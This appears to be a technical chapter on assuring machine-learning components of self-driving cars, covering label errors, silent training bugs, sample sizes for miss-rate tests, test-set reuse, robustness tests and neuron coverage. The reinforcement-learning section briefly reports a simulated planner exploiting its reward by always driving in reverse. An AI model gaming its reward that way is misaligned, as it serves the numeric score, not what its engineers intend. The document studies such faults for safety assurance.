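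Timing also causes errors in data from lidar, a laser scanner. A rotating lidar may take a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, during which a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres. If a labeller fits a box around that car using points recorded 30 milliseconds before the box's official time, the box is 0.9 metres out of place. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in driving data sets. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best.

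Some apparent labelling errors result from gaps in the data requirements. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a Toyota Prius in Waymo's public data whose box is 0.4 metres wider than the car's factory width, because the labeller included the mirrors. A planner that has to pass close to the Prius needs a width that includes them. The team should decide which width to use and tell the labellers before they start.

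Wrong labels can make a test score almost meaningless. Penquitt and colleagues tested detectors against both the original and the new labels, using average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. On KITTI, RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. It had probably learned the original labellers' habits, including which objects they left out. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable across the data sets, but these two detectors swapped places on KITTI.

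How much label errors harm training depends on their type. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) deliberately introduced errors into the labels of aerial photographs before training. Raising the rate of missing labels to 60% lowered average precision by less than 2 points, whereas errors in 30% of the boxes nearly halved it. Missing labels could still be harmful in road data. If labels go missing at random, the remaining ones still include examples of every kind of pedestrian, but they may not if labellers always skip people who are half hidden behind cars.

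Software can help find the errors by running a detector over the images and sending confident detections that have no label to people for checking. This is much cheaper than relabelling everything, but in the pedestrian study it missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box where the errors were. The team should therefore also have people label a random sample from scratch. They should label it carefully, because Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

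### Training faults that raise no alarm

Even with perfect data, a training program with a bug can run to the end and produce a plausible model. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), who introduced *TFCheck*, an early tool for catching such bugs, pointed out that methods for testing models generally assume that the training program has none.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 of these silent errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, and most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. In one case, several processes that loaded data started from the same random seed and so fetched identical examples. In another, a program resized its images to 1,024 pixels across instead of 224. The best-known case involved BLOOM, a language model trained on 384 processors. Copies of certain layers should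 have stayed identical on every processor, but they diverged for ten days without visibly affecting the loss, the error measure that developers normally watch.

The TrainCheck tool looks for broken rules rather than unusual scores. It first records healthy training runs, such as the official examples that come with a framework, and generates possible rules from a few templates, such as "two values always match" or "one operation always takes place inside another". It then checks each rule against the recordings. If a rule holds in some cases and fails in others, TrainCheck searches for a condition that separates them, and discards the rule if it can't find one.

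The method depends on the condition. In the BLOOM example, weights must match across processors only in layers that the software copies whole instead of dividing up. Without that condition, the rule that weights match held in just 1 of every 39 recorded cases, so a tool that kept only the most reliable rules would have discarded it.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Methods that watch the loss, accuracy and similar signals caught only two. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2%. When TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, its false alarm rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2%. It can raise more false alarms when it has less to learn from. In one investigation of a new bug, rules learned from a single type of program raised 100 alarms, of which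 48 were irrelevant.

One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made training stop too early. The other corrupted the saved copy of the model, which is worrying because that copy goes into the car. Developers can guard against this by reloading the saved copy and checking that it gives the same outputs as the model in memory. TrainCheck also can't detect a wrong label or a badly chosen setting, since a run can follow all the usual rules with either.

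### Equal scores, different models

Even when the data are good and the training run is correct, chance can greatly affect how a model behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but more than 2 points on pixelated ones. They called the problem underspecification because the data and the training method allow many models that fit equally well but behave differently on inputs the data don't cover.

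A pedestrian detector might rely on the outline of a body or on the contrast between dark clothes and a pale road. Both cues work on a dry afternoon, so the internal test score doesn't show which is better. The contrast cue fails on a wet night, and which cue the model uses may depend on the random seed.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also did better on unfamiliar data. But this trend runs across models of widely differing accuracy, and it gives little help in choosing between models that score almost the same. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real data sets on which the relationship was reversed. In Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example, the developers train many models, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose between them by weighing missed signs against false detections.

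In practice, a team can train several models with different seeds and compare them on stress tests, which concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose five detectors each miss about 2% of pedestrians in the ordinary internal test, but miss 3%, 4%, 4%, 9% and 15% in 200 encounters on rainy nights. A team that had trained only one model would have had a 2 in 5 chance of getting one that missed at least 9% on rainy nights, and the ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness.

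The standard error for a 4% miss rate on 200 encounters is about 1.4 percentage points, so the first three models are effectively tied, while the fifth is clearly worse. The team should check its choice on other rainy nights, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. It should also collect more rainy-night data for training, since the wide spread shows that the present data do not determine this behaviour. All these images have to come from the developers' own sets, because verification data used to choose a model can no longer be used to verify it.

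### Why a mathematical guarantee doesn't settle it

Learning theory offers a different kind of assurance. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than it did in training. One of the simplest is

R ≤ R̂ + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here R is the error rate on new inputs, R̂ is the error rate on the n training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new inputs.

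A medium-sized image network has about 25 million parameters. If each uses 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible networks, and ln N is about 555 million. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 16.7. The formula therefore guarantees an error rate of no more than 1,670%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take 2.8 trillion images. Even a network with a million parameters of 8 bits each has a margin of 1.7, or 170%.

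More refined bounds are tighter. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained limits of roughly 16% to 22% on the error of small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The networks' measured error was about 3%. The result was an advance in theory, but a limit several times higher than the measured error is of little use for showing that a component misses no more than one sign in 5,000.

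The bound is loose because ln N allows for every network that training might have produced, including absurd ones. If the team fixes the model first and then tests it on fresh data, N is 1, and 10,000 independent examples give a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If it compares 20 finished candidates on those examples, the margin is 1.7 points. Holding data back therefore gives a much tighter bound than analysing the training set. Neither method covers a change in conditions. Also, 10,000 frames from a few drives amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent examples.

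### When a reward takes the place of labels

Planners trained by reinforcement learning usually learn in a simulator from a numerical reward, so there are no labelled images to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL. It replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and the developers do not see the verification plan.

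The four data properties still apply, but largely to the simulator. It has to reproduce the vehicle's movements accurately, supply sensor readings like those of the real vehicle and cover the operating conditions. Balance now refers to how often the planner encounters each situation. This is harder to control than the contents of a data set because the planner's own actions determine which situations it encounters next. For example, a planner that learns early to stay away from obstacles gets little practice escaping from them.

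In the paper's example, a small simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and may collide with an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The developers reward it for getting closer to the goal and subtract 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore reduces the reward as much as 100 unsafe steps. The penalty for the 21st unsafe step is the same as for the first, although the 21st breaks the requirement. A reward, like a set of labels, only approximates what the engineers want, and the planner may learn to exploit the difference. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that collects its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous for its cargo.

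| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed when the verifiers started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back and revise its plans. Their case is sound, but the success rates are inconclusive. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so 60.2% doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%. The 57.6% from 250 trials doesn't establish that it is below 60% either. The time in unsafe zones is the clearer failure. Even the passing average of 15.9 steps proves little, because the requirement limits each mission, and some missions may have gone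 far over 20.

The developers and the verifiers also relied on the same simulated world. This example exists only in simulation, but for a real vehicle, a simulator that modelled the tyres' grip incorrectly would mislead both teams in the same way, and hiding the verification plan would not prevent this.

### Freezing the candidate

The developers must freeze the chosen model's weights, pre-processing code, decision thresholds and software versions before independent testing begins, because a change to any of these can change the output. This applies whether the model learned from labels or from a reward. They hand the model over with a log of how they gathered the data and another of how they built and selected the model.

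These records can show that the process was sound, and the internal results can show that the candidate is worth testing independently. The results don't provide a reliable failure rate, because the developers used them to select the model. Neither the records nor the results can reveal a condition that nobody put into the data requirements. If the team never thought of pedestrians with umbrellas, its images may contain hardly any, and the detector can pass every check in this phase even if it can't detect them.

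## Measuring perception on held-out data

After the developers freeze the detector, a separate group tests it on the verification data. This test can provide the first credible estimate of the detector's failure rate. How credible the estimate is depends mostly on decisions the group makes before running the test.

### Designing the test

The group first defines the population, which is all the situations to which the result should apply. In the crossing example, this could be every encounter between the car and a person on or near a crossing, in three named towns, at any hour and in any weather within the operational design domain. The definition also needs a time limit. Pai notes that a miss rate can change as the inputs drift, so a failure probability holds only while the inputs stay stable.

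The group then decides what to count. Encounters are a better unit than frames, because a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car may appear in a hundred frames, and the detector's results on those frames tend to be right or wrong together. An encounter is one meeting with one person, from the moment the person becomes visible until the car has passed. The group has to write down what makes an encounter a miss. It might count a miss if the detector hasn't confirmed the person by the time the car is 50 metres away, or if the detector later loses the person for more than half a second. It also needs rules for awkward cases, such as five children crossing hand in hand. The children share the same light and background, so counting them as five encounters would overstate the evidence.

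If the test cars save a recording only when the detector reports a pedestrian, people it never detects will be missing from the test data, and the measured miss rate will be close to zero however bad the detector is. The group should instead pick drives at random from the intended routes and hours. It should find the pedestrian encounters independently of the detector, for example by having people watch the whole recording or by using a sensor that the detector doesn't use.

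Before the test, the group also fixes the number of encounters and the number of misses it will tolerate. Afterwards, it reports an interval as well as the miss rate. One miss in 15,000 encounters is a miss rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, but a component with a true miss rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would miss at most once in that many encounters about 6% of the time.

### How many encounters are enough

If a component misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The group wants n to be so large that a component with an unacceptable p would rarely manage this, say at most 5% of the time:

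(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Conversely, n encounters without a miss support a claim that p is below about 3/n.

Pai derived a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000, from the hazard analysis of the aircraft braking aid. The group therefore needs about 15,000 approaches to No Entry signs without a miss, or about 7,500 flights at Pai's assumed two signs per flight. If the group tolerates one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. The product np must then reach about 4.74 instead of 3, which raises the number of approaches to about 23,700.

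Tolerating a miss may look lenient, but it mainly protects good components from bad luck, as the last two columns show.

| Misses tolerated | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |

A component whose miss rate is half the maximum allowed will probably fail all of these tests. Developers should therefore aim for a miss rate well below the limit or plan a much larger test.

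The group has to choose its row of the table in advance. If it plans for 15,000 encounters but extends the test to 23,700 after seeing one miss, a component exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Pai gives a different sample size, 26,393 independent images, for estimating how often the network misses the sign in a single image. With that many images, the estimate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being off by more than 0.012. The figure comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution. Pai mentions that a normal approximation would need fewer images, and about 6,800 would be enough. Either sample could be used to check the requirement of at most 10% missed images, but not the requirement of at most one missed sign in 5,000.

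### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the encounters are independent and that the sample is representative of operation. Counting whole approaches avoids the problem of correlated images, but approaches can be correlated too.

Suppose the 15,000 encounters come from 300 drives with 50 encounters each. On one drive in 500, dirt on the lens makes the detector miss half of all pedestrians, and on the other drives it misses nobody. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000, five times the limit. If the misses were independent, the chance of seeing none in 15,000 encounters would be about 1 in 3 million. It is actually 55%, the chance that none of the 300 drives has a dirty lens. In the worst case, where the encounters on a drive all succeed or all fail, the group has only 300 independent observations, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% but no lower. More drives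 with fewer encounters on each would provide better evidence for the same labelling effort.

A mismatch between the test sample and operating conditions can be just as misleading. Suppose a detector misses 1 person in 20,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. If 2% of the test encounters are at night, its expected miss rate in the test is 7 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit, but if 30% of encounters in service are at night, its true miss rate is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, well over the limit. The group can reweight the results to match the share of night-time encounters in service, but only 300 of its 15,000 test encounters were at night. Even if the detector missed no one in those 300, the group could conclude only that the night-time miss rate is below 1%.

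Reweighting also works only for differences that someone has noticed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out that researchers usually assume a benchmark's training and test images come from the same distribution, and that both leave out many rare conditions. Its example is a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes. A test set from the same summer, however large, would not reveal the problem.

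If both assumptions hold, a pass supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that this frozen model, with this hardware and these thresholds, misses fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters in the stated population. The 95% means that the test would pass a component with a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 or higher no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular component is good enough, which also depends on how many bad components reach the test. The pass doesn't support the same claim for a retrained model or another town.

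### Children at night

A detector can have a low average miss rate and still often miss people in a particular group. The numbers below are invented, and the last column gives the highest true miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

| Group | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adults at night | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
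| Children by day | 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Children at night | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The detector misses children at night 30 times as often as it misses people in general. Excluding these children would lower the overall miss rate from 0.4% to 0.3%, a change that few readers of a test report would notice.

A detector can meet a strict overall target and still have a high miss rate for a small group. If children at night make up 1% of encounters and the detector never misses anyone else, it can miss 1 in 50 of them and still meet an overall miss-rate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The safety team has to decide whether that is acceptable and, if not, set a separate limit for the group.

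Separate limits require much more data. Applying the same limit to children at night takes 15,000 encounters with them, and random sampling would yield that many only after 1.5 million encounters in total. The testers therefore have to seek out such encounters, for instance by driving near evening sports clubs, and reweight the results when they calculate the average.

With 20 groups, the test requires 300,000 encounters, and a good component will still probably fail. A component whose miss rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance of passing in each group, but only a 1 in 400 chance of passing in all 20. To raise that to 95%, the testers have to allow up to four misses per group, which takes about 46,000 encounters in each group and 915,000 in total. For the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the road-sign example, even the zero-miss test would take 26 million encounters.

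Teams rarely have the resources to do this, so they have to choose a few groups for which a failure is plausible and would be serious, and name them before the test. If a supplier may choose afterwards which groups to report, it can report those that passed by chance. Among 20 groups exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Scores that count every error alike

Published results for detectors are usually based on precision and recall, and they seldom give a miss rate per encounter. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of which each match a different pedestrian, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

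A detector attaches a confidence score to each box. Developers choose a threshold, and the car ignores boxes that score below it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and researchers often average it over object types. A single number makes detectors easy to rank, but a car drives with one threshold, and the area includes thresholds that no developer would choose.

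Half of the detection score in nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, comes from average precision. The other half measures how accurately the matched boxes reproduce an object's position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. The score ignores how dangerous each missed object is.

Precision also doesn't measure how often a car would brake for nothing, because it depends on how many real objects are around. False alarms can't be counted per encounter, since no one is encountered, so the testers should count them per hour of driving and set a separate limit for them.

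### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A planner-centric metric judges a detector by how much its errors would change the car's plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions:

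PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position at a future moment, the sum runs over those moments, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores zero. A detector that reports a phantom car straight ahead scores badly because the predicted path stops short, while a phantom behind the car hardly affects the score.

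Philion and colleagues then picked scenes in which their planner-centric metric and the nuScenes score gave opposite rankings of two sets of errors, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' choice matched the planner-centric metric in 79% of 730 responses. This is weak evidence about crashes, because the errors were artificial and some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

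The choice of metric can determine which detector a team buys. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on nuScenes using average precision and two variants of it. The latency-aware variant compares each predicted box with the object's position when the detector finishes computing. The planning-aware variant leaves out hidden objects and rejects any box whose nearest surface is more than half a metre farther away than the object's.

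| Detector | Average precision | Latency-aware | Planning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.4 | 49.2 | 26.0 |
| TransFusion-L | 64.3 | 53.6 | 27.0 |
| CenterPoint | 56.3 | 46.7 | 36.9 |

A different detector leads each column. BEVFusion combines cameras with lidar and takes 119 milliseconds per scene, compared with 80 for the other two. When Tanaka and colleagues ran the detectors with faster software on the same processor, BEVFusion took only 20 milliseconds and led the latency-aware column too, with 68.0. A latency-aware score therefore depends on the hardware and software as well as the detector, which is a good reason to test the whole component.

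To test whether their metric tracked driving, Tanaka and colleagues gave a planner the true positions of all objects, then shifted those within 20 metres by 0.6 metres. Average precision was almost the same whether the objects moved closer (83.2) or farther away (83.3). The planner's driving score in closed-loop simulation rose slightly, from 0.928 to 0.935, when they moved closer, and fell to 0.858 when they moved away. The planning-aware metric also differed, at 76.6 when they moved closer and 24.7 when they moved away. But it fell just as low, to 25.0, when objects beyond 20 metres moved away, which hardly affected the driving, so it overstates the harm of distant errors. Tanaka and colleagues also didn't test driving with the three detectors themselves, so the table doesn't prove that CenterPoint is the safest.

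Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, likewise penalise boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away. In their closed-loop simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision, 0.81 for the nuScenes score and 0.93 for a version of the nuScenes score that included their own measure. They also retrained SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path, to give more weight to the near side of each object. The retrained model's nuScenes score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team selecting on that score would have rejected it, even though the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%.

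*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) found weaker support for planner-centric metrics. It tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes each and compared the number of collisions with several offline scores. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with collisions, and the nuScenes score 0.91. Metrics based on how far the detector's errors moved the planned path reached at most 0.77. The highest correlation, 0.96, came from average precision with extra weight on nearby objects, which is much simpler than running a planner.

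This result deserves some weight because Schreier and colleagues weren't promoting a metric of their own. But they used a single planner, and their planner-centric measures were simpler than Philion and colleagues'. Eight of the 16 detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, which widens the range of quality and makes high correlations easier to get. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.73 to 0.97. Average precision can evidently separate poor detectors from good ones, but this result doesn't show whether it can choose between two good ones, a task for which Tanaka and colleagues and Liao and colleagues found it inadequate.

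Another approach skips the planner and calculates how hard the car would have to brake. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) follow each missed or phantom object for as long as the error lasts, so their unit is close to an encounter. For an object at a steady speed, the braking needed is

a = (v − u)² / (2 · (R − (v − u) · t))

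where v is the car's speed, u the object's speed, R the distance between them and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary car 40 metres ahead calls for braking at 2.7 m/s². If the detector is still missing it at 20 metres, the figure is 6.1 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues place in their most severe class.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more needless braking. On Argoverse 2, another driving data set, CenterPoint would have caused more than twice as much needless braking as AB3DMOT. A ranking of systems by the consequences of their errors can therefore depend on the roads and on how the data set samples them, just as a failure rate does.

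These metrics still overstate danger. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that Kaul and colleagues' method rated critical were not in the test car's path, because the method ignores lanes and assumes that a distant car might swerve across. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding failures worth examining and advise against using it to certify safety. That seems the right role for all the weighted scores. They help developers choose between candidates and testers decide which errors to look at first, but none converts into a probability of missing a person. The pass criterion should remain the number of dangerous misses per encounter, with "dangerous" defined by the hazard analysis.

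### How a test set wears out

Verification data lose their independence through reuse, just as internal test data do. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 4%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 encounters. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will have a measured miss rate of about 2.8% by luck alone. Reporting that figure would understate the true miss rate by almost a third, even though no version was trained on the test images.

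In 2019, Recht and colleagues investigated whether years of reuse had made the test sets of two standard image classification datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, unreliable. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) recount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, and slight differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. This may reassure researchers who only want to rank models, but it is closer to bad news for a safety case, because even a careful attempt to sample the same population again produced a noticeably different error rate.

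Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the effect of reusing a test set. They trained 36,000 models on small image and text tasks, tried 30 settings at a time, and picked the best setting using either separate data or the test set. Picking on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 cases the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked equally good models almost half the time. The rankings barely changed. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 20 versions of a model gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 20 unrelated models would.

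They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they disclose it. This is reasonable for comparing models but not for verification. A safety target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is a fiftieth of a percentage point, so tuning can inflate measured performance by an amount that is negligible in a ranking but many times the target. They also tested only the effect of selecting among settings, whereas engineers who see the failed images can train on similar ones.

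The recent evidence for detection benchmarks is less direct. When Penquitt and colleagues corrected the labels of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, the average precision of Grounding DINO dropped from 56.9 to 52.1, mainly because the new labels included small objects that the model had missed. The drop reflects label errors rather than reuse of the benchmark, but researchers who keep selecting models on the same flawed labels partly favor models that reproduce the errors.

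Competition organisers limit access to test data so that it stays useful for longer. In the AI City Challenge, a contest in tracking people and objects across many cameras, competitors never receive the test labels. According to *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), the organisers cap the number of submissions, calculate interim scores on a random half of the hidden test set and use the whole set only for the final ranking. *Woodscape Fisheye Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that a contest for detecting objects in fisheye images from cars drew 1,492 submissions from 120 teams. Its organisers allowed each team only two submissions in the test phase, which could still add up to 240 evaluations on the same data.

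Limiting developers' access to held-out tests slows their work. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that results from the official server of a simulated driving benchmark took up to four weeks to arrive, while a similar amount of simulation took three to six hours on the developers' own computers. A company with a release date will be tempted to give its developers more access than it should.

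Fresh data are the more thorough remedy but also the more expensive one. If a test car meets 20 relevant pedestrians an hour, 15,000 encounters take 750 hours of driving, and people then have to label them. Even with new encounters for every test, repeated attempts raise the chance of a wrong pass. A component exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The testers should therefore log every attempt, including the failures, and decide in advance how many they will allow. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5% across ten attempts, each test needs about 26,500 encounters without a miss instead of 15,000.

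## Robustness tests, coverage measures and formal proofs

Fifteen thousand encounters on ordinary roads may include no thick fog and no failing camera. Testers can go beyond their recorded drives by corrupting the recordings to see how the output changes, measuring which conditions or parts of the network their tests have reached, or proving that no input within a given range produces a wrong output. Corrupting images is easy and suits almost every perception component. Proofs require specialist work and so far are useful mainly for small networks with few inputs.

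### Damaging the images

A robustness test starts with labelled images of pedestrians and adds blur, fog, noise or a sensor fault at increasing strength. The labels stay valid because these changes don't move the pedestrians. By applying all four changes at five strengths each, a team can turn 1,000 labelled images into 20,000 test cases without labelling anything new.

Simulated damage to test images must follow the physics. The share of an object's contrast that survives fog is roughly e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, that is 47% when visibility is 200 metres, 22% at 100 metres and 5% at 50 metres. An even grey veil over the whole picture would make near pedestrians too faint and distant ones too clear. Simulated sensor faults must be realistic too. A frozen camera keeps delivering a sharp but outdated picture, so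 testers should replay an old frame while the car moves on, as well as blacking out the image.

Raising the strength of a perturbation in steps shows where performance collapses. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give an example using a network that locates a simulated car on a track 1.8 units long. They added random noise to a picture of the car without changing the car's true position.

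| Noise (standard deviation) | Position error | Error as a share of the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 32% |

The first step of noise does more harm than any later one. This result comes from a single picture, and a real test would repeat the steps on hundreds, but it is a good reason to test mild damage as well as severe.

The team can convert these results into a failure rate only if it knows how often each strength occurs on the road. The results are most useful at the edge of the operational design domain. If the domain allows driving in fog with visibility as low as 100 metres and the miss rate jumps at 150 metres, the team has to retrain the detector or narrow the domain.

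### Checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody has labelled the images or when there is no single right answer, as with a steering angle. It checks a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. For example, adding light rain to a picture of a straight road should barely change the steering angle. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two early metamorphic testing tools for driving. DeepTest applies geometric changes to camera images, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to redraw a road scene with rain or snow.

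The tester has to choose relations that hold. Mirroring a picture should mirror a detector's pedestrian boxes, but it also puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road and reverses the lettering on signs. Rain shouldn't change the steering on a straight road, but it should lower the speed. The tolerance for differences in steering angle matters too, since a limit of 0.1 degrees would flag harmless differences and a limit of 10 degrees would miss errors that take the car out of its lane.

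A detector can also be consistently wrong. If it misses a wheelchair user in both the dry and the rainy picture, the relation holds and the test passes. Metamorphic tests are therefore best for searching large unlabelled recordings for suspicious cases, which people then examine.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this idea to neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that are covered. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, a network of six neurons has a coverage of 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

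Neuron coverage can be too easy to satisfy. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. But *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 slightly altered digit images covered every neuron. Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes five, including one adapted from a criterion that aviation engineers use for ordinary software.

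Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to better tests. They used eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from camera images, and generated 2,095 sets of test images with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to the pixels that make a network fail. They modified the attacks to activate more neurons and then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they don't call the measure useless.

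Their faults were all adversarial, so they don't show whether coverage predicts ordinary mistakes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) addresses this by grouping misclassified images that seem to share a cause and counting each group as one fault. For four small image classifiers, it compared neuron coverage with the number of faults in random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images. The 20 correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only 2 were statistically significant. A measure of how varied the images were correlated more strongly with the number of faults, but still weakly, at 0.25 to 0.39.

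A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that coverage-guided tests find fewer defects than attacks that follow the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the error. It also found that retraining on the gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. Coverage can therefore help a team generate unusual tests, even though it is a poor measure of whether there are enough tests.

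Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) defend coverage with a new measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They accept that the existing criteria correlate little with the quality of a test set, but blame this on treating neurons one at a time, so they measure how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this score can fall when a team adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance of its outputs is 100, but adding two tests on which it outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

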